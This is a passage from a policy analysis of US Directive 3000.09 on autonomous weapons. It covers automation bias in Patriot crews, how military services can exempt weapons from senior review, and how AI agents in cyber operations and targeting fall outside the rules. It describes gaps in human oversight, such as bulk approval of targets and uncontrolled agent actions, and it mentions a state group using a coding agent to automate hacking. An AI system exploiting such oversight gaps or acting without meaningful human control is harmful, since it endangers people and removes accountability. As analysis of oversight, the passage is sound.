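Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice more than it deserves. It makes a veto less likely even when there is time for one, because an operator who assumes the computer is right has no reason to look for a mistake.

Hawley traces this trust to the Army's training after the 1991 Gulf War. Because Patriot had appeared to succeed against Iraqi Scud missiles, the Army taught crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. Operational tests had already shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information didn't reach the training courses. The Army's own inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns criticized training built on "rote drills" and concluded that the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

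In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper to warn the air-defense community about the risks of relying on automatic mode. Twelve years later, a senior member of the investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

Boredom adds to the problem. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center and asked for Hawley's study, described a Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching a machine that nearly always works. Their attention fades, they are slow to notice when something abnormal happens, and they then need time to understand the situation before they can intervene sensibly. These delays use up the override window. Over time, operators also lose skills they rarely practice.

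Hawley thinks more practice in simulators helps less than people expect, because the cases that need a skilled veto are unusual and hard to reproduce in training. He also argues that automation often increases the training a crew needs, since operators must understand how the software reaches its decisions to recognize a bad one.

After 2003, the Army added more oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. It also tried moving firing decisions from two people in a van to a larger coordination center. But Hawley reports that in a 2006 test of new software, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the training standard prepared them for. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred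 in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

Hawley took part in the work he describes, and he had an interest in showing that the Army should have listened to him. But two other sources support his main findings. The Defense Science Board also said the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and the British inquiry listed the crew's training among the causes of the Tornado's loss.

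Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn ran a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task in a national-security setting, with help from a human or an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent they said the helper was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same pattern holds for weapon crews, a short course could make operators more confident in the computer without making them better at catching its mistakes. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the results may not apply to crews who have months of training and are facing an incoming missile.

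Expertise doesn't fully protect operators from automation bias either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's research center CSET, finds that interface design contributes to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It also compares Patriot with Aegis to show how an organization's policies and procedures affect the bias. It recommends consistent design, particularly for systems likely to be upgraded, and clear explanations to existing users when a new version departs from the old approach. Patriot's history supports that advice, since crews gradually moved from operating the system to supervising it while much of their training stayed the same.

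Operators can also trust a system too little. Hawley accepts that large missile attacks require a high level of automation and warns that a crew that keeps interfering could be overwhelmed. A crew that vetoed every engagement in 2003 would have saved both aircraft but let nine ballistic missiles through.

### Supervising the battle instead of each shot

Defenders of the exemption can reply that an operator doesn't have to stop the first wrong shot to supervise the weapon over a whole battle. The operator can switch the weapon off after an error, narrow what it may fire on, or keep it off when there is no threat.

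The directive's reference to "unacceptable levels of damage" gives this reply some support, because it implies that some damage may be acceptable. The drafters also had in mind weapons such as Trophy, whose individual interceptions nobody can stop. If the definition required an operator to be able to stop each one, Trophy wouldn't be operator-supervised, so some supervision of the battle as a whole must count.

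But the definition also refers to the ability to "terminate engagements", and a single engagement can do unacceptable damage. Shooting down an airliner would be hard to justify even if the operator prevented the next mistake. On the most sensible reading, supervising the battle is enough when one mistake would do little harm, such as firing at a mortar round that was going to miss, but when one mistake could kill a planeload of people, the operator needs a realistic chance to stop it, or the commander needs to keep such aircraft out of the weapon's reach. The text doesn't state this distinction, and a program office could reasonably object that it adds a condition.

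The events of 2003 tested each kind of battle-level supervision. After the first error, commanders changed how the launchers worked, and the F/A-18 was lost under the new arrangement. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defense. That prevented further mistakes, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

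So an operator's ability to switch the weapon off leaves two groups of people unprotected. The first is whoever the weapon hits before anyone recognizes the error. It may hit more than one aircraft in that time, as the second jet's narrow escape from the Gettysburg shows, and probably will if a software fault affects every friendly aircraft in the area. The second is the people the weapon was defending, if switching it off exposes them to the next attack. A commander in the middle of a saturation attack may decide to leave a faulty weapon on because switching it off would be worse.

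Networks and shared software make a weapon's first error harder to contain. After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy found that the IFF problem affected more than its cruisers, according to The War Zone. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system. When many ships run the same software, stopping one weapon after an error does not prevent the same error on the other ships, whose operators may not yet know about the first.

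Changing the settings also helps only if the designers have provided useful ones. Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there during a nuclear war would have been a legitimate target. Patriot operates lower down, among airliners and friendly jets, but inherited a mode that gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement. Operators have much more control over a weapon when they can set it to exclude slow objects, known flight routes or a particular direction of approach.

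Designers therefore decide much of this before any operator uses the weapon. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is fielded, and it wants certification before the government awards a contract. A useful test of an exempt weapon would present trained crews with an unannounced friendly aircraft and a broken IFF system in the last hour of a long shift. Testers would compare how long the crew took to stop the weapon with how long the weapon took to do harm. The directive requires realistic testing, but not this comparison.

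## Who decides that a weapon is exempt

The armed service or defense agency that develops a weapon normally decides whether the local-defense exemption covers it, although the directive does not state this outright. The Department of Defense requires services and agencies to submit for review any autonomous weapon "for which approval is required", so a service that concludes its weapon is exempt doesn't submit it. In 2023 Human Rights Watch called for more clarity about who determines that a weapon needs the review.

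### What the weapon is for, not what it can do

The decision depends on how the service intends to use the weapon. For example, a supervised gun at an airfield might have software that can track and hit a truck as easily as a drone. The gun can be exempt if the service intends it only to stop massed drone attacks on the airfield, but it needs the senior review if the service plans to put it beside a road to destroy enemy trucks.

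Judging a weapon by its intended use makes sense because most guns that can hit a drone can also hit something else. A test based on capability would send nearly every air defense to the senior officials, including the familiar ones that the drafters wanted to exempt. But testers can't measure a gun's purpose the way they can measure how quickly it stops firing. They have to infer it from the service's written requirement, the plan for the gun's use, the training course and the controls. The most convincing evidence would be a limit built into the weapon, such as software that rejects ground targets and that crews can't change, but the directive doesn't require any particular kind of evidence.

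A service may also intend a weapon for several uses, only some of them exempt. One non-exempt use should be enough to require the review, by analogy with the rule for weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. The flow chart is less clear, because its question about semi-autonomous weapons is whether the service "only" intends to use the weapon that way, but its question about local defense doesn't include "only".

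### The record, the advisers and the commander

The directive indirectly requires officials to document the decision that a weapon is exempt. It makes the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment responsible for ensuring that the department's acquisition guidance includes this requirement. Officials should document the decision before formal development and again before fielding, whichever acquisition route the program takes. The directive uses "should" for this timing, but "will" for most of its instructions.

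The directive doesn't specify who signs the record, what it must contain or who outside the service receives a copy. A single sentence stating that a gun is for base defense might meet the requirement. A useful record would identify the kind of base and attack, the warning time crews can expect, the other air traffic nearby and how an operator would stop a mistaken shot. The under secretary could require all of this in the guidance without a change to the directive.

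A service that is unsure whether a weapon needs the review can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which also supports the senior reviewers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that Horowitz described the group in 2023 as "essentially a clearing house" for people with that question. The group advises on it only when a service or agency asks, and the directive gives it no power to call in a weapon for review. Asking helps a cautious program office avoid discovering just before fielding that its weapon needed the review, which could cause a long delay, but an office that wants to avoid the review has a reason not to ask.

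The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation provides another check from outside the service. The director approves operational test plans for the largest programs and others selected for oversight, and evaluates whether those weapons meet the testing standards. This applies to exempt weapons too, but the tests check whether a weapon works reliably, not whether it qualifies for the exemption. A program for an inexpensive counter-drone gun may also be too small for the director to oversee.

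Once the weapon is in the field, combatant commanders must ensure that nobody uses or modifies it outside the exemption without senior approval, so they need to know what the exemption covered. Suppose a commander moves a gun from a base to a hilltop 30 km away to close a valley to all aircraft. If the record describes the gun's purpose only as "air defense", the commander may not realize that the new use needs approval. The approval process is also poorly suited to the battlefield, because it was designed for decisions about development and fielding. A commander who expects an attack that night would probably need a waiver from the Deputy Secretary.

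### When a weapon changes

The senior officials must review a weapon they have already approved again if it changes so much that their approval no longer covers it. They need to review a weapon they have never reviewed only if its intended use falls outside the exemptions.

The table applies these rules to a gun that defends a base. The middle column assumes that the gun needed the original review because the service also intended, and still intends, to use it for something outside the exemption.

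| Change | Gun that senior officials approved | Gun that was exempt |
|---|---|---|
| A trained neural network replaces rule-based software | New review if the algorithms differ substantially | No review |
| The service adds small drones to a target list of rockets | New review if the targets differ substantially | No review if the drones attack too fast or in too large a number for people to handle |
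| The service adapts the gun for a base in a city instead of a desert | New review if the surroundings differ substantially | No review |
| The service modifies the gun because it expects new enemy decoys | New review if the expected countermeasures differ substantially | No review |
| The gun also fires at the people who launched the rockets | New review, since the targets differ substantially | Review, since people aren't materiel |

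The difference arises because a review creates a baseline. Senior officials approve particular software for particular targets and places, so someone can compare a new version with the one they approved. An exempt weapon has no such baseline. This has some logic, because if reviewing the first version would have added little, reviewing the second may add little too. But any of the first four changes could make the gun more likely to hit the wrong thing, even though they leave its purpose unchanged.

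As with the unarmed boat that later gets a gun, no review is needed when engineers add automatic fire to a gun that crews used to aim by hand, provided the new mode is only for exempt uses.

Testers must still examine changes to an exempt weapon for new "operating states", which could include searching, tracking and firing, and test each one as the operational test director instructs. If a change affects how the weapon moves between states, for example by letting it go from tracking to firing without action by the crew, the whole system may need another operational test. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of something that could change a system's operating state. Lawyers must also review the legality of modifications.

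These checks could well catch a dangerous update, but they don't require anyone to reconsider whether the weapon is exempt. The flow chart covers modifications proposed "for formal development or fielding", so the service should go through the chart again at those points. A routine software update to a gun already in service may not clearly count as either.

### The semi-autonomous label

A service can also avoid the senior review by classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous. This exemption is much broader than the one for local defense. As long as an operator selects the targets, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack people as well as equipment, including on offense, far from any base and without time pressure.

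Tan writes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but that militaries field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". One of his examples is Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognize and track targets by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as supervised by an operator who can step in, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must decide whether to attack each target the drone finds. If so, the drones could be autonomous weapons but work as semi-autonomous ones because of their design and operating procedures.

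The label is accurate if operators actually make that decision. Tactics alone can also be enough, as with homing missiles that lock on in mid-flight. Software that won't fire without the operator's consent is a stronger safeguard than a written procedure, which a crew under attack might ignore.

Whether a weapon is correctly labeled semi-autonomous can depend on what counts as a "mode", a word the directive doesn't define. If crews can switch on automatic targeting, the weapon has an autonomous mode and can't be exempt as semi-autonomous. If engineers have disabled that function and only an update could restore it, the weapon probably has no such mode for now. The update would then make it autonomous and require the senior review, unless another exemption applied. But an inspector couldn't see this change from outside.

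The limits of a "specific target group" are also unclear. Tan imagines a brigade sending a drone swarm to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is debatable whether a person has still selected the targets. Tan wants the Pentagon to clarify such cases and warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

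Outsiders can find it hard to tell which label is right. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya's civil war, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone had attacked without a link to a human operator. Its manufacturer disputes this and states that an operator is meant to carry out its strikes.

### What the public record shows

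In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson stated that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Human Rights Watch also quotes a Congressional Research Service primer, first issued that month, which found that no weapon was "known to have gone through" the process. The spokesperson's statement is more informative because it came from the department itself. It could mean the military had built no new kinds of autonomous weapon, or that the services had classed every candidate as exempt. It doesn't show how many exemption decisions the services had made.

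After the 2023 reissue, officials stopped saying whether any weapon had gone to review. At a briefing for civil society groups that January, an official said the department was "constantly having conversations" about whether particular weapons should go to review but that he couldn't comment on individual systems. In September, a spokesperson gave DefenseScoop a similar answer without explaining the refusal. An unnamed senior Pentagon expert had said more in August, telling the outlet that the department had "started that process" but that the details were classified. This suggests that at least one weapon was under review by then, though the expert may only have meant that the new procedures were in place.

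The March 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's primer omits the earlier statement that no weapon is known to have gone through review. It notes instead that senior officials haven't publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing or has developed lethal autonomous weapons. In July, Tan had found neither reports that the US military had authorized the deployment of offensive, fully autonomous weapons nor an official denial.

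Congress gets more information than the public. Recent defense laws require the department to:

- notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and explain it;
- report to those committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons;
- notify Congress of any waiver of the senior review.

As the Congressional Research Service describes them, none of these laws specifically requires the department to report exemption decisions. The annual report might cover some exempt weapons, depending on what the department counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. The research service distinguishes such weapons from ones that an operator supervises and can stop. Congress could therefore learn of every waiver without learning that a military service had exempted new weapons.

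The department has a legitimate reason to keep some details secret, since an enemy could learn from them which weapons fire automatically and at what targets. But that reason doesn't explain why it couldn't publish how many weapons each service has exempted or sent to review.

### Hegseth's push to field counter-drone weapons faster

Exempt weapons still go through the ordinary checks, but Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 speeds up several of them for counter-drone systems. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the department's announcement. Hegseth set a 10-day target for legal reviews and told officials to grant interim or conditional approvals if testing shows "low or manageable risk". If they haven't acted on a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office.

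The Pentagon argues for faster approvals on the grounds that delays also endanger people. *Глава Пентагона поручил ускорить внедрение в армию систем борьбы с БПЛА*, an article on the memo in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, quotes Hegseth as writing that approvals often get stuck in slow, disconnected processes that put troops at risk. He adds that the department won't disregard the law or safety or take unjustified risks with new technology. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force told Vincent that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat." The announcement states that the memo doesn't authorize anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

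Much of this is reasonable. If one service has already tested a gun, a second service gains little by repeating the test while drones fly over its bases. According to ExecutiveGov, under the memo, commanders should also weigh the danger of waiting alongside the risk of using the weapon.

The paperwork requirement still makes approval easier than rejection, because an official who rejects a request must send the task force a signed explanation. ExecutiveGov reports that officials must use existing approvals and test results to speed up decisions for commanders who face "the same threat". This rule also has a weakness, because the same drones might threaten both a desert base and a base beside a city, where missed shots and falling debris would endanger far more people.

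Ten days may be enough for lawyers who already know the gun. They may need longer if it uses a trained network to identify drones, because they would want to know how often the network mistakes light aircraft for drones. The lawyers have some flexibility, since the ten days don't start until they have the necessary information and the limit applies only "generally".

The corrected copy of 5 November kept the push for speed but changed how the lawyers coordinate. Vincent reports that in the September version, a deputy general counsel for the Pentagon's new unmanned-systems office was to help coordinate a "fielding review". The November version removes that lawyer's role and the line about the fielding review. Completed legal reviews now go to the General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser. Pentagon spokespersons didn't immediately explain the change, which may only reflect a reorganization.

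The task force also has two jobs that could conflict. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Moves To Speed C-UAS Use In The Homeland, Expands JIATF’s Roles* reports that the memo has it coordinate safety reviews and gives it a role in legal reviews, along with authority to remove bureaucratic obstacles. If leaders judge the task force by how quickly it gets weapons to bases, it may find it hard to tell a service to slow down.

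The announcement doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, so a counter-drone gun that isn't exempt still needs the senior review. It is unclear whether the 30-day rule applies to the senior officials. The memo gives program offices another reason to interpret the exemption broadly, because a service can record an exemption itself, while a review by three senior officials could cause the kind of delay Hegseth wants to eliminate.

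Pressure for speed extends beyond counter-drone weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth started Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the unmanned-systems office will develop a new acquisition process with rapid testing and fielding. The directive's testing rules apply to any such process. A draft Senate bill would go further by giving a new robotics command authority over operational testing, so the organization that wanted a weapon could also test it.

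### The shortage of people to check the AI

*Artificial Intelligence*, a Government Accountability Office report of 14 October 2026, examines how the department carries out its responsible-AI policy. Three of the ten posts were filled in the responsible-AI division of the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The division supports the services, which have to put the policy into practice themselves. It doesn't approve weapons, so the vacancies affect exempt weapons only indirectly.

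The auditors also surveyed officials from 10 AI projects, including systems that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story by NPR, gives the results. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were still at an early stage.

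Ten projects are a small part of the 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February, and neither account identifies any of the ten as an exempt weapon. The answers on monitoring are still worrying. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and aren't a binding instruction. But Directive 3000.09 separately requires the services to provide for monitoring that shows when an autonomous weapon needs more tests. If one of those three projects was an autonomous weapon, an official working on it didn't know whether the service would continuously monitor it.

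The department's coordination has been weak too. Its Responsible AI Working Council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that more collaboration could have helped with problems they had during that gap. The council still has no charter, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the AI office was being restructured.

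That restructuring also placed the AI chief under the authority of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Until August 2025, the AI chief had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. Under Directive 3000.09, the AI chief monitors AI in all autonomous weapons, including exempt ones, and advises the Secretary. The AI chief may therefore have to send a warning about a weapon through the Under Secretary, who is responsible for developing new technology.

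In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth argued that such concerns matter less than speed. He described military AI as a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what people intend. But speed and responsible use may conflict less than he implies. According to GAO, the Pentagon created its responsible-AI approach partly to speed up adoption, reasoning that troops will use a system sooner if they trust it. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing shortage, but hadn't carried out either by 22 October.

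## Which AI agents the directive covers

Much of what AI agents do for the US military is outside Directive 3000.09. No part of the directive applies when an agent hunts for intruders on a computer network, sorts intelligence reports or flies an unarmed drone.

None of the directive's requirements apply to a system it excludes, whereas an exempt weapon is excused only from the senior review and still has to meet the rest.

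The directive doesn't mention AI agents, so officials have to classify each one by what it does. The label "agent" won't help them much. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* warns that industry is largely setting the initial definition of an agent, and that inconsistent definitions undermine acquisition, testing and oversight.

### Cyber, unarmed and non-weapon systems

Three exclusions matter most for AI agents. The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" (paragraph 1.1.b.(1)), unarmed platforms (1.1.b.(2)) or systems "that are not weapon systems" (1.1.b.(7)).

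Horowitz explained the cyber exclusion to DefenseScoop when the department reissued the directive in January 2023. He believed the 2012 version had already left cyber out, and the update did not change that. He said that other policies govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need "at this time" to add a cyber requirement to the directive.

That is a sensible reason not to write the same rule twice, but only if the other policies require comparable checks, and he didn't name them. The technology has also changed since then. Just Security recounts Anthropic's November 2025 finding that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to automate 80 to 90% of a hacking operation against about thirty targets. In its cyber strategy, the US government now promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for both network defense and disruption.

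The exclusion covers attack as well as defense. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army Cyber Command program to build agents that move through an adversary's computer systems by themselves and "neutralize" targets. The command told potential contractors that neutralizing a threat could mean disabling it, temporarily or completely, or deleting it. The law of war applies to both cyber and physical attacks, but the exclusion depends on the means of attack and not on the damage. An agent that chose and wiped an enemy's servers by itself would therefore not need the senior review required for a drone that chose and bombed them by itself, even if the servers ran a power station.

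The directive excludes "cyberspace capabilities" but doesn't define the term. The department's dictionary of military terms describes them as devices or programs designed to create an effect in or through cyberspace. The exclusion makes more sense if it covers only software that does its harm by interfering with other computers. Taken literally, "through" might also include software that sends a firing order over a network, but that reading would exclude so many modern weapons from the directive that it can't be right.

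The directive excludes unarmed platforms, but an agent flying one can bring another aircraft's weapon under the directive. Suppose an agent flies an unarmed drone and holds a laser on a truck so that another aircraft's bomb can home in on it. The drone is excluded because it is unarmed. The directive also excludes laser-guided munitions, but only if "the operator" guides them manually, and the glossary defines an operator as a person. That exclusion doesn't cover the bomb when an agent aims the laser. The bomb is then semi-autonomous if a person chose the truck, and part of an autonomous weapon if the agent chose it.

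### Six agents

The table applies the 2023 text to six invented agents.

| What the agent does | Result | Deciding paragraph | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolates computers on a network under attack | Outside the directive | 1.1.b.(1) | Giving it control of a physical weapon |
| Recommends targets to a commander | Outside the directive | 1.1.b.(7) | Building it into a weapon, which would be exempt as semi-autonomous under 1.2.d.(1) |
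| Jams incoming drones | Covered but exempt | 1.2.d.(4) | Letting it fire a gun when jamming fails |
| Assigns interceptors, which launch unless an operator vetoes them | Covered, and exempt if it meets every condition for local defense | 1.2.d.(2) | Using it against slow, isolated attackers, or giving the operator too little time to stop it |
| Controls the guns of an uncrewed vessel | Covered, and exempt if it defends the vessel against objects and an operator can stop it | 1.2.d.(3) | Sending the vessel to hunt other boats |
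| Orders a strike on a missile launcher, which a weapon carries out | Covered, and needs the senior review | 1.2.c | Having a person select the launcher |

The network agent is unusual because it doesn't need the local-defense exemption, even though its situation closely resembles the one behind that exemption. According to Breaking Defense, the Army invited 14 technology companies in 2026 to an exercise in which an adversary used AI to launch "salvo after salvo" of cyberattacks, arguably faster than human defenders could respond. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that participants discussed which defensive processes the Army could eventually automate fully. One result was Project Griffin, which AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, describes as an effort to let detection agents respond autonomously "in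 conjunction with a human operator".

For now, the Army keeps people involved by choice. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes the command's chief, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, as saying in October that all of its agents' work had "a human in the loop". He also said that his staff were deciding, daily and weekly, what to let agents do by themselves. Directive 3000.09 does not require them to get approval before letting agents do more.

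The jamming agent has fewer conditions to meet than the other exempt weapons that choose their own targets. Paragraph 1.2.d.(4) exempts autonomous weapons that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets", provided they comply with a separate directive on non-lethal weapons. This exemption doesn't require that an operator be able to intervene, that the weapon be defending a base, or that the attack be too fast for people to handle. An agent could jam drones all night with nobody watching and still be exempt from the senior review, though its military service would have to show that commanders had exercised appropriate judgment in setting it up that way.

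It is less certain that jamming is always non-lethal, because a drone that loses its signal may land, fly home or drop onto a street. The paragraph seems to classify the weapon by the force it applies, here a radio signal, rather than by what happens to the drone afterward. A lawyer could object that jamming a drone above a crowd can be lethal in practice. The duty to minimize unintended engagements, including unacceptable collateral damage, still applies.

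Jammers also need permission to use radio frequencies, since they can disrupt friendly and civilian signals. Hegseth's counter-drone memo orders a review of how to speed up requests for that permission, according to the announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. It also supports Project Spectrum Strike, AI-driven software that would coordinate and authorize the government's use of radio spectrum. This software may therefore approve the frequencies that automated jammers use.

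An agent that chooses among several tools is harder to classify, because a different rule may apply to each. For example, an agent might be able to jam a drone, break into its control software or shoot it down. Jamming is exempt, hacking is probably excluded as a cyberspace capability, and shooting has to meet the local-defense conditions. If shooting doesn't qualify for an exemption, the whole weapon needs the senior review, however rarely the agent shoots.

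### When an adviser becomes part of the weapon

Tan points out that it isn't clear how the directive applies to "agentic warfare." The company Scale AI uses the phrase for systems that would "plan, test, and execute" multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders. Execution may involve a weapon even if planning alone does not.

The directive uses the department dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which covers a weapon, its related equipment and whatever else it needs to work on its own. Fire-control software meets that definition because a missile battery can't aim without it. A program that compiles target lists for a headquarters probably doesn't, since the bombs and missiles work just as well with a list people wrote.

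One way to classify cases in between is to ask what would happen if no one did anything after the agent produced its output. If nothing would fire, the agent is advising, but if an interceptor would launch, the agent is performing part of the weapon's function, even if it runs on a server in another country. The directive doesn't contain this test, but it follows from the definition of an autonomous weapon, which depends on whether the system needs "further intervention by an operator".

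Software that only advises can still be part of a weapon, as when a semi-autonomous weapon suggests targets to its operator. The directive's testing rules therefore apply to recommendation software built into a launcher, but perhaps not to the same software installed at headquarters, even though the effect on the person reading the recommendation may be identical.

A program office can't take advantage of this difference by connecting an excluded agent to an exempt missile if no person chooses among the targets the agent supplies. The agent alone isn't a weapon, and the missile alone is semi-autonomous because it hits only the targets it receives, but together they form an autonomous weapon.

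If the agent instead sends its order to a pilot, the missile still counts as semi-autonomous because a person fires it, even if the pilot does whatever the software instructs. An agent could therefore choose every target in an air campaign without becoming part of a weapon under the directive. But it would have no authority to give such orders by itself. The White House defines the chain of command in NSPM-11 as a "succession of individuals", so a commander would have to adopt the agent's choice as an order.

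On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a network of AI agents that advise commanders. It is developing the network with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses include "predictive targeting".

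The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This is consistent with the directive's definitions as long as the commander really decides what to attack, though an agent that finds a launcher and proposes striking it comes close to selecting a target.

### Approving targets in bulk

When an agent proposes targets faster than people can examine them, it is doubtful whether a commander is really deciding. Critics raised that concern at a hearing in Washington in September, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

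Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a talk covered by AFCEA (2026) that the Army teaches that one fire support cell can handle 13 or 14 targets a day. In Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, he said the military was striking "more than 1,000 a day". His total was 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day, so the higher figure can only describe the busiest days. The average is still about 25 times the standard for one cell. Many cells can work at once, so these numbers don't prove that anyone approved targets carelessly, but Stanley attributed the pace to new digital tools, not a larger staff.

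Suppose an agent proposes 200 targets, four of them wrong, and an officer has ten minutes to approve the list. Even if a proper check takes only 10 seconds, the officer can check just 60 targets. Checking in random order and with perfect judgment, the officer would catch about one of the four mistakes on average. If the officer then approved the rest unchecked, weapons would be sent at the other three wrong targets.

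Under the directive, the result depends on what the officer approved:

- An officer who approves a fixed list of 200 identified targets has arguably selected each one, even after only a glance. The weapons remain semi-autonomous and skip the senior review.
- An officer who approves every mobile launcher in a district until midnight hasn't selected individual targets. A type of target isn't a "specific target group", so a weapon that acts on this standing authority without another human decision is autonomous. It also needs the senior review, because striking launchers isn't local defense.

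The directive sets no minimum time or level of attention for selecting a target, so a person who presses "approve all" may satisfy the definition while exercising very little judgment. The weapons would still have to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a senior official could reasonably conclude that three seconds per target is too little. But semi-autonomous weapons don't go through senior review, and if the agent that wrote the target list is outside the directive, the testing rules don't require anyone to measure how often its proposals are wrong.

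Automated checks might offer better protection than reading every entry. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, targeting experts hope more automation could catch errors, for example by checking proposed targets against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to examine. If that check reliably put the four bad targets at the top of the list, the officer could catch them all in 40 seconds, but if it missed one, the officer would have even less reason to read the rest of the list and find it.

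### Where targeting doctrine is heading

Bloomberg's report covered the new edition of the military's joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved the edition in April 2026 without announcing it. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current systems "a human initiates actions". According to the chapter, the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

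AI that acts while a person monitors it sounds much like an operator-supervised weapon such as Phalanx or Patriot. Those weapons react to something flying toward them, while joint targeting also covers attacks that the United States starts. The doctrine doesn't amend Directive 3000.09, so an operator-supervised weapon that started such attacks would still need the senior review.

The chapter describes a possible future, and the doctrine is more cautious elsewhere. It warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them.

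A Pentagon official, asked about the doctrine, told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The earlier announcement of Agent Network made that claim about only one system. This broader claim is harder to assess because it depends on what the official counted as AI. Aegis in automatic mode does select and strike targets, though it follows fixed rules that many people wouldn't call AI today.

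### Rules for AI that isn't a weapon

Agents outside the directive still have to follow other rules. Directive 3000.09 requires testing of AI in weapons. NOTUS reports that it doesn't cover the use of AI or specific testing protocols for it, which is true of AI in general. For other uses of AI, the most important recent document is NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that also ordered the directive's update.

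In it, the White House requires all AI in national security work to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to follow the law and government policy. Agencies must test it for security and function. They must also ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. They may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are accountable for meeting those obligations.

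The memorandum left the details to later documents. It set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for a policy on governing AI in national security systems and for a classified annex. Standard methods for testing AI were due for White House review by 3 October.

For an AI agent, the most relevant term is "controllability", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Under this definition, an agent that disconnected a hospital's computers by mistake could count as controllable if someone noticed an hour later and reconnected them. The standard for an operator-supervised weapon is stricter, because a person must be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

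Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the memorandum kept the language on human accountability from its Biden-era predecessor but dropped the requirements for several layers of review before deployment. It also finds no dedicated oversight mechanism for the rules on censorship, bias and surveillance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Both appeared within days of the signing, before any follow-up documents were due.

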